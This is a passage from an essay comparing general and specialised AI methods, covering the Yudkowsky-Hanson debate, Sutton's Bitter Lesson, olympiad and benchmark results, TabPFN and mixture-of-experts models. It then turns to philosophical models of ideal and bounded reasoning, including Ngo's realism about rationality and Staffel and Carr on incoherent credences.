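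This dispute depends on how much different tasks have in common. Suppose 1,000 services each need some general knowledge that takes 100 units of effort to learn and a special skill that takes 1. The total is 101,000 units if each service learns everything separately, but 1,100 if the general knowledge is learned once and shared. If the general knowledge instead takes 1 unit and each special skill takes 100, sharing reduces the total only from 101,000 to 100,001.

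The services could get the saving without merging if they all rented the same general model. Many companies now sell products that work this way. A product for lawyers and a product for programmers may send questions to the same language model with different instructions. Drexler was right that developers would sell AI as services and mostly keep training separate from use. But the language model behind these products is much broader than the services he described.

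### Sutton's argument for general methods

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave a reason to expect this breadth in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power have eventually beaten methods that build in human knowledge. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built their knowledge of the subject into their systems, which helped at first. Then computing became cheaper, and systems that relied on search or learning overtook the earlier ones.

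For example, suppose hand-built knowledge helps a system as much as a thousandfold increase in computing power. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a GPT-4-era review of the two men's predictions, the computing power used to train machine-learning systems doubled every six months between 2012 and 2020. At that rate, a general competitor would need ten doublings, or five years, to catch up.

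Sutton describes the contents of minds as hopelessly complex, and concludes that researchers should build in only the methods that can discover such complexity. On this view, a capable system has complex contents, as Hanson argues, although its builders need to supply very little of them, as Yudkowsky argues. But Sutton's general methods require a great deal of computing power, which Yudkowsky didn't expect.

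The argument is also compatible with specialised methods. It is about how people should build systems, and a general method can produce specialised ones, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it wrote the specialised SAT solvers.

### What happened to the forecasts

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares what each man said in the debate with what happened over the following 15 years or so. These are its main verdicts relevant to general and specialised systems.

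| Question | Yudkowsky expected | Hanson expected | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| What drives progress? | Mostly better algorithms | Mostly hardware and many small improvements | Hanson |
| Can AI systems share what they learn? | Only with difficulty | Yes, as designs become standard | Hanson |
| Do they need accumulated human knowledge? | Much less with the right architecture | Yes | Unclear |

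The first two verdicts have held up well. Language models do far more than Cyc without using its hand-written statements. Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as clever as a human one. Language models have needed vastly more hardware than that. He also suggested that about ten insights might take a program from below human ability to above it, but researchers have since made many small improvements.

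Hanson was right about shared designs, but the evidence for shared content is weaker. Most developers now use the transformer, so an improvement to it can help with language, images and speech. But one commenter on the review objected that two language models can't exchange what they know by passing their internal states to each other. Another said that developers mostly retrain new systems and reuse little from old ones.

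On human knowledge, I would place language models closer to Hanson's view than the table does, because they learn from a large part of everything people have written. But nobody had to enter that knowledge as separate modules, the way Lenat did.

Yudkowsky's strongest case against Hanson is about generality. He said years later that Hanson had expected developers to train AI separately for many fields, and that GPT-3 generalised even more widely than he himself had argued it should. The review found no clear forecast of this kind in the debate, though it did find Yudkowsky arguing that nobody could automate a job such as biology research without building a mind that could learn many other jobs too. None of this tests his central forecast that an AI redesigning itself would make a sudden jump.

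### From specialists to general models in mathematics

Competition mathematics offers a clearer test, because specialised and general systems have attempted the same kind of problem. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school students six problems each year. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on that year's problems. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry, and AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. Together the systems solved four problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas students have two sessions of four and a half hours.

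A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini solved five of the six problems for 35 points, enough for gold. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. An experimental OpenAI model got the same score. Google had prepared Gemini by giving it a selection of good solutions and some hints about Olympiad problems. Specialised methods were still useful. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that combines a language model with proof search in Lean and a separate geometry solver, also solved five problems.

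General models have since begun to produce research. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many of them with proofs in Lean. It warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Outsiders can't yet try the model on other subjects, so they can't tell how general it is. But the work is divided between a model with broad knowledge, which looks for the proof, and a narrow program that only checks it.

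The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests generality more directly. Its small interactive games come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. The model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the record of earlier turns that the model can consult.

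The lower score is fairer for comparing models, because every developer's model can use the same harness. Even that score is strong evidence against the idea that each unfamiliar game needs its own program. The 37-point difference shows how much a general model can depend on the software around it, as Hanson would expect. But the extra software manages context, which is useful for almost any long task, so it is fairly general too.

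### One model for many small tables

Statisticians have long chosen between methods such as linear regression, decision trees and nearest neighbours for each new table of data. TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, replaces much of this choice with one pretrained transformer. The researchers trained it on millions of artificial tables, each generated by a randomly chosen set of causal relationships. They hid some values in every table, and the network learned to predict them from the rest.

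TabPFN takes a new table in which only some rows have known answers and predicts the missing ones without changing its weights, much as a language model learns from examples in its input. Training on artificial tables makes it approximate Bayesian updating, with those tables as its prior. If 30% of them contained a certain kind of relationship, the network would start with a credence of about 0.3 in that relationship.

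Hollmann and colleagues report that TabPFN did better than all earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. For classification, it took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest competitors tuned for four hours. In 2025, another group of statisticians found that it sometimes did better than specialised methods on problems it wasn't designed for, such as estimating how a treatment's effect varies between people.

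This is one of the best examples of a single method replacing many, but it has limits. The network compares rows with one another, so a table with ten times as many rows needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. The 2025 version was meant for at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns, though later versions can handle more. It also ignored column names, so it couldn't use the chemical knowledge that Norton considers essential. Given a few melting points, it would treat bismuth and wax alike unless other columns distinguished them. And because its prior comes from the artificial tables, it needs more data to learn relationships that those tables rarely contain.

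### Experts inside a network and tools outside it

Many large language models use a design called a mixture of experts, which sounds like a collection of specialised methods. In some layers, several smaller blocks of weights, the "experts", replace one large block, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. This lets a model store more without doing more computation for each token.

The name "mixture of experts" is misleading, because designers don't usually assign a subject to each expert, and training adjusts the router and all the experts together to reduce one measure of error. Mistral examined its model Mixtral, which has eight experts in each of its 32 layers and uses two per layer for every token, and found no obvious division by topic. The model used the experts in similar proportions for biology and philosophy papers, and the clearer patterns concerned syntax, such as indentation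 in computer code. Each layer has 28 possible pairs of experts, which gives about 10⁴⁶ possible routes through the network. We can therefore learn almost nothing about how many methods of inference the model uses by counting its experts. The design shows only that it is efficient to leave most of the experts idle at any moment.

Tools are better evidence for several methods, because people can inspect each one separately. A language model can search a database, send a proof to Lean, or write a short program to multiply two numbers. It could write and run a route planner for the delivery van, or call a simulation of the atmosphere to forecast tomorrow's rain.

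A more capable model would still have reason to hand arithmetic to an ordinary processor. Mixtral uses about 13 billion weights for each token, which takes roughly 26 billion arithmetic operations. An ordinary processor multiplies two nine-digit numbers in a single instruction and always gets the right answer. A superintelligence might multiply the numbers perfectly in its own network, but it would waste computing power that it could use for harder problems.

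A general model with tools therefore chooses between programs, as SATzilla does. It can also write a new tool when no existing one is suitable, read the results and decide whether to believe them. But the weighting rules for a mixture of forecasters guarantee results nearly as good as the best forecaster's, and the model's choice of tools has no such guarantee.

### Two readings of the same results

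Researchers can accept all these results and still disagree about what they mean. Oldenburg and colleagues trace many such disagreements to the difference between realists, who think intelligence is one capacity, and pluralists, who think it is many. For example, as models grow, their error falls along a smooth curve on many kinds of task. Realists read this as progress towards a universal algorithm. Pluralists reply that developers have become good at raising scores on tests that people chose.

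In 2023 Microsoft researchers led by Sébastien Bubeck wrote that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of general intelligence. They treated its poor planning as a missing component that engineers could add. Melanie Mitchell had warned in 2021 against treating success at narrow tasks as a first step towards general intelligence. She quoted the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

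Oldenburg and colleagues describe a similar dispute about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Some of the suddenness may come from the scoring. Suppose a smaller model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 50% of the time, and a larger one 90% of the time. If the digits are independent and only a perfect answer counts, the score rises from 3% to 59%. This explains the jump but doesn't show whether the model calculates as people do, which is what realists and pluralists disagree about.

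Some of the disagreement is about how to add up scores. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined universal intelligence as a weighted sum of an agent's performance in all computable environments, so which of two systems ranks higher can depend on the weights. Suppose one system scores 0.9 at forecasting and 0.5 at proofs, and another scores 0.6 and 0.7. The first leads by 0.70 to 0.65 if the two tasks have equal weight, but the second leads by 0.675 to 0.60 if proofs count three times as much. The weights don't affect the ranking only when one system is at least as good as the other at every task.

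General models have come closer to that position than most pluralists expected, but they haven't reached it. The specialised SAT solvers were often many times faster than the best general ones, and a language model can't match a processor at arithmetic. Oldenburg and colleagues allow for positions between the two extremes, such as believing in one universal process while testing each field separately. The record up to late 2026 fits an intermediate position. One general way of learning can produce a system competent in many fields, which does better still when it can build and use specialised methods.

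## How to model ideal reasoning

A general system that builds and uses specialised methods can be modelled as an approximation to a perfect Bayesian, as an efficient program for its hardware, or as a group of specialists. No one model of ideal reasoning fits it neatly, and the best choice depends partly on what the model is for.

Baron's normative models are for judging reasoners, and his prescriptive models are for advising them. Other models might be for predicting what a reasoner will do, or for designing one. To judge the superintelligence's credence of 0.8 in its unproved conjecture, a judge only needs to know whether the conjecture is true. An adviser might suggest testing more cases or looking for a related theorem. A predictor has to know the reasoner's actual habits, including the bad ones, to work out its next credence. A designer also has to know how long each method takes to run.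 Ngo's Blockhead objection, that a lookup table can give perfect answers without showing how to reason, is therefore a problem for designers but not for judges.

Very capable reasoners are especially difficult to predict. A weak chess player can be sure of losing to a modern program without being able to predict its moves. Anyone who could predict them all could play just as well. One participant in a debate that Ngo started in 2018 argued more generally that, unless a problem is easy, accurately predicting a powerful problem-solver's answer takes either a similar amount of computation or a better algorithm. But people can prove general properties of a program without running it, and a model of ideal reasoning could help with that.

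### Momentum or fitness

Ngo asked whether rationality is more like momentum or more like reproductive fitness. The momentum of an everyday object is its mass times its velocity, and physicists can prove exact results about it. Biologists rely on fitness just as much, but nobody can write a simple equation that gives an organism's fitness in terms of its traits. Thick fur helps an animal in the Arctic but harms it in a desert, and the effect of almost every other trait also depends on the environment.

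Ngo doubted that rationality resembles momentum, a belief he called "realism about rationality." He thought this belief made several other ideas seem natural. One is that a given body of evidence supports one correct credence, even for a reasoner with limited computing power. Another is that contradictory beliefs are very bad even when they cause no obvious harm.

Ngo wrote the essay after arguing with a friend about whether it is acceptable to have contradictory moral preferences. The friend compared this to accepting an intuition that 51 is prime, when it is 3 × 17, and thought such a contradiction would break someone's thinking if their mind were scaled up to be far more intelligent. Ngo replied that a much smarter agent could still be "weirdly modular", as humans are, rather than unified, and that describing it as having "beliefs" might be only roughly accurate.

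Demski answered that rationality is probably more like fitness, but that this matters less than Ngo thought. Fitness is hard to calculate, yet biologists have built a successful theory around it. Kin selection, for example, explains why animals help their relatives. A gene for helping full siblings, who share half of an animal's genes on average, can spread if the sibling gains more than twice as much fitness as the helper loses.

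Daniel Filan, who accepted a form of realism, expected a theory of bounded reasoning about as neat as electromagnetism. The equations of electromagnetism are the same everywhere, but to use them an engineer has to measure some properties of each material. Demski objected that any theory precise enough to account for practical differences in speed has to depend on the hardware. The two views are partly compatible, since the definition of bounded optimality is general but takes a particular machine as an input. But bounded optimality is less neat than electromagnetism, because it needs a description of the whole machine and of every environment it might face, rather than a few numbers for each material.

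### Whether a theory would be useful

Rohin Shah raised a different doubt. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit co-founded by Yudkowsky, hoped that a better theory of rationality would help people build safe AI. Shah thought the theory would be too imprecise for that. A programmer can build a search engine without thinking about logic gates because the gates almost always behave as expected. But an imprecise theory supports only conclusions close to the theory itself, as evolution supports the prediction that overusing antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria.

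Precision matters so much because errors compound. Suppose a system relies on ten components, each component relies on ten predictions from a theory, and the errors are independent. If each prediction is right 99.99% of the time, the whole system works about 99% of the time. If each is right 90% of the time, a component works 35% of the time and the whole system works about once in 38,000 attempts. Filan replied that engineers can allow for errors, as they do when they design computers that keep working after some transistors fail. But they need to know roughly how large the errors are, and Shah doubted that a theory of rationality would provide useful limits on them.

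*Something like realism about rationality*, an Issawiki page, separates Shah's argument into three premises: imprecise theories rarely help with anything two or more levels above them, real AI systems are at least that far above theories of rationality, and those theories will always be imprecise. The page suggests that Demski would reject the last premise, while Yudkowsky might reject the first. It also points out that Ngo doubted there was a mathematical theory of rationality to find, while Shah doubted that finding one would help make AI safe. Only Ngo's claim bears on whether all reasoning has a single standard, since someone could agree with Shah and still think that a perfect standard exists.

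After Demski criticised the essay, Ngo restated his question as whether intelligence is well defined in the limit. One organism can be fitter than another, but it is hard to describe a perfectly fit organism. It might live forever and have unlimited offspring, but no environment could support it. Perfect rationality might make just as little sense, even if some reasoners are clearly better than others. Demski replied that logical induction had already moved away from this kind of limit, because it describes how a reasoner with finite computing power improves.

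Altair (2025) argued in *Agent foundations* that researchers can make progress on the theory of powerful agents without experiments, since such agents don't exist yet. One reader objected that humans and current AI systems do exist, and that a theory that explains nothing about either is unlikely to be right about their successors. The reader quoted a remark by Ngo, who later changed his mind, that planetary motion is unusually easy to describe mathematically, and that someone who studies happiness or successful start-ups should rely more on experiments. Another reader pointed to Turing machines and information theory as ideas that came mostly from abstract thought.

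In the same discussion, Ngo wrote that he now held a view very close to the realism he had criticised, though he would have to reread his essay to say how close. He also thought researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. He didn't set out a full argument there, so his change of view doesn't settle the question.

### A defence of unreachable ideals

Philosophers have had a similar argument about human reasoning. Carr's *Why Ideal Epistemology?* defends the study of norms that no human can satisfy, such as being certain of every logical truth. Critics say that such norms aren't about ordinary rationality, that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible, and that a standard everyone fails can't distinguish a careful scientist from a conspiracy theorist.

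Carr replies with an example. Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. But given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true and use the same ranking of possibilities from best to worst, but the second takes the delay as fixed. Similarly, a reasoner ought never to forget evidence, but if it has forgotten some, it ought to have credences that fit what it remembers. On this account, ideal and ordinary norms share one ranking and differ only in which limitations they take as fixed.

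Carr goes further and argues that everything below the top of the ranking depends on convention. People usually excuse someone for having a limited memory but not for overestimating their own driving ability, although both failings are widespread and training can reduce both. Carr thinks no deep fact determines which failings to excuse. Deciding which of a superintelligence's failings to excuse would be even harder, because its limitations might be quite unlike human ones.

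Carr also imagines a mathematician who goes straight from the axioms of arithmetic to the theorem that every whole number is a sum of four squares (for instance, 7 is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1). The inference is valid, so an ideal reasoner could make it, but most people would call it a lucky guess. Carr's explanation is that people can check only simple steps, and they share a small set of accepted rules so that they can trust one another's conclusions. A reasoner that follows these rules may sometimes have to give up a true belief, so the best available way of reasoning need not be the one closest to the ideal.

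This is a good defence of logical omniscience as a standard, but it works less well for learning from evidence. Suppose one reasoner needs to see 23 black-nosed quokkas before it is 80% confident that all quokkas have black noses, and another needs only 19. Carr concedes that each reasoner may expect its own rule to be more accurate, in which case a community that picks one rule does so by convention. Unlimited computing power wouldn't remove this choice, because it is a choice of prior.

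Carr also considers the economist Amartya Sen's objection that a hiker can compare two mountains without knowing which mountain is the tallest in the world. Carr answers that a complete theory of limited reasoners needs an account of the ideal, as well as the facts about the reasoners' limitations and conventions. But this answer doesn't show how to use the ideal to compare two reasoners who both fall short of it.

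### Getting closer to the ideal

An obvious proposal is that a reasoner who can't be perfectly coherent should be as coherent as possible. In *Unsettled Thoughts*, Staffel (2018) argues that less irrational credences are generally, but not always, more accurate and better at guiding action. For example, suppose a reasoner has a credence of 0.8 in A, the claim that a new scientific theory will pass its next test, and 0.4 in not-A. Its penalty for inaccuracy is the sum of the two squared errors.

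| Credence in A | Credence in not-A | Penalty if A is true | Penalty if A is false | Sure loss to a bookmaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 20 cents |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.185 | 0.985 | 10 cents |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.98 | none |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.72 | none |

The reasoner could become coherent by lowering its credence in A to 0.6, but if A is true, its penalty would rise from 0.20 to 0.32. Lowering both credences by 0.1 instead would reduce the penalty whether A is true or false, as would every step along the straight line from the original pair to 0.7 and 0.3. Among coherent pairs, only those with a credence in A between about 0.684 and 0.707 are guaranteed a lower penalty than the original pair.

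*Settling the Unsettled* similarly summarises Staffel as arguing that reducing incoherence reduces losses from Dutch books, while only certain ways of becoming coherent guarantee greater accuracy. Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, thinks this strategy for explaining why incoherence is bad needs a small adjustment.

The right correction is easy to find for two credences, but for credences in 300 related statements there can be up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of true and false to consider. Nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case, so a superintelligence would have to decide which of its incoherences were worth looking for.

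A superintelligent reasoner would also have to learn while its credences were still incoherent. In *Updating Incoherent Credences*, De Bona and Staffel (2021) note that the standard updating rule isn't defined for incoherent credences, and extend the Dutch book argument for updating to cover them. In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic objects that comparisons between incoherent reasoners depend too much on luck.

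For example, suppose a reasoner has a credence of 0.6 in a theory and 0.5 in its being false, which sum to 1.1 instead of 1. It thinks an experiment has a 0.5 chance of a positive result if the theory is true and 0.2 if it is false, and its overall credence in a positive result is 0.4. It applies Bayes' theorem to each credence separately. After a positive result, the credences become 0.75 and 0.25, which are coherent. After a negative result, they become 0.50 and 0.67, which sum to 1.17 and so are less coherent than before. Whether the same rule corrects or worsens the reasoner's initial mistake therefore depends on the experiment's result.

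Another problem is that a coherent method can be poor. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* gives the example of someone choosing among three cars with automatic transmissions.

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

A buyer who always chooses the cheapest automatic car is consistent but will buy a dangerous car to save a dollar. A more sensible buyer chooses the safer car when prices differ by less than $1,000, and the cheaper car otherwise. This buyer might prefer car A to car B and car B to car C because each is safer than the next, but prefer C to A because C is $1,200 cheaper. These preferences are circular, but most of this buyer's choices are better than the first buyer's.

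The paper argues that adding methods to a toolbox has a similar effect. A reasoner with more methods is more likely to have a suitable one for each problem, but it is also more likely to apply different methods to similar problems and get conflicting answers. The better fit is a reason to keep many methods even if the answers become somewhat less coherent. But this trade-off isn't inevitable. A better formula for weighing price against safety would give the car buyer both good choices and consistent preferences, and a superintelligence could often do the extra calculation. It would still face the trade-off on problems that used all its computing time.

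### Four models of one judgement

Each model can be applied to the same case, the theory of continental drift. In 1912 the meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined. He pointed to matching rocks and fossils on both sides of the Atlantic, but had no convincing account of what could move a continent. Most geologists rejected the theory until the 1960s, when magnetic patterns in the ocean crust persuaded them that the sea floor was spreading. Suppose a superintelligence had to assess the theory in 1912, with only the evidence available then.

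A coherent Bayesian starts with a prior, say 0.1, for continental drift. If the fossils are twice as probable with drift as without it, the credence rises to 0.18. If the magnetic patterns are later 100 times as probable with drift, it rises to 0.96. The same evidence in the opposite order would give the same result. In this model, working out a mechanism by thought alone doesn't change the credence, because a coherent reasoner is logically omniscient.

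A bounded-optimal program has to decide how much time to spend on the theory. Suppose a full investigation takes 1,000 hours and saves 5,000 hours of other work if the theory is right. With a credence of 0.1, the expected saving is only 500 hours, so the program shouldn't investigate. But suppose it can first run a 20-hour check that every true theory passes and a tenth of false ones pass. If it investigates only after a pass, it will investigate 19% of the time, and the expected gain is 500 − 190 − 20 = 290 hours. Under this model, we should therefore expect the program to use quick filters, such as "ignore theories without a mechanism" if that usually works, and the filters to sometimes reject a true theory.

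In a market of specialists, a fossil expert and a physicist can disagree about continental drift even if neither has a complete theory of the Earth. If the fossil expert gives drift a credence of 0.8, the physicist gives it 0.1, and the physicist has twice the weight, the combined credence is 0.33. Bets on drift might take 50 years to settle, so the market would have to adjust the weights using smaller questions that can be settled sooner, such as the age of rocks under the Atlantic.

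A pluralist like Norton would look for the facts that make each inference good. For example, fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small reptile, occur in both Brazil and southern Africa. This supports continental drift because the animal probably couldn't have crossed an ocean. Seabird fossils found in the same places would be much weaker evidence. The pluralist predicts that a superintelligence would judge theories differently in geology, medicine and mathematics, and that no single formula would cover them all.

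| Model | What it idealises away | What would count against it as a model of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent Bayesian | Inventing hypotheses and working out what they imply | More capable reasoners remain just as incoherent on questions they have time to think through |
| Bounded-optimal program | The search for the best program | Methods stay the same when deadlines, hardware or typical problems change |
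| Market of specialists | The cost of running every specialist, and delays before bets settle | Weighting specialists by their records does no better than weighting them equally |
| Case-by-case pluralism | How a reasoner finds the relevant facts and settles conflicts between fields | One general procedure judges theories in many fields as well as the methods developed for each |

A supporter of any of these models could explain away most such findings. A Bayesian can choose another prior, someone who favours bounded optimality can assume different costs, and someone who favours the market model can adjust its starting weights. A pluralist can say that a successful general procedure had learned the relevant facts in training. A fair test would have to fix these assumptions before observing the reasoner's behaviour.

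One way to test these models would be to give a capable reasoner more time to think about a new theory, but no new evidence. A perfect Bayesian's credence wouldn't change. A bounded-optimal program might change its credence, but only while it expected further thought to be worth the time. A logical inductor's credence could keep changing as its traders corrected one another. Pluralism makes no general prediction about this case, so it is hard to refute but of little use to a designer.
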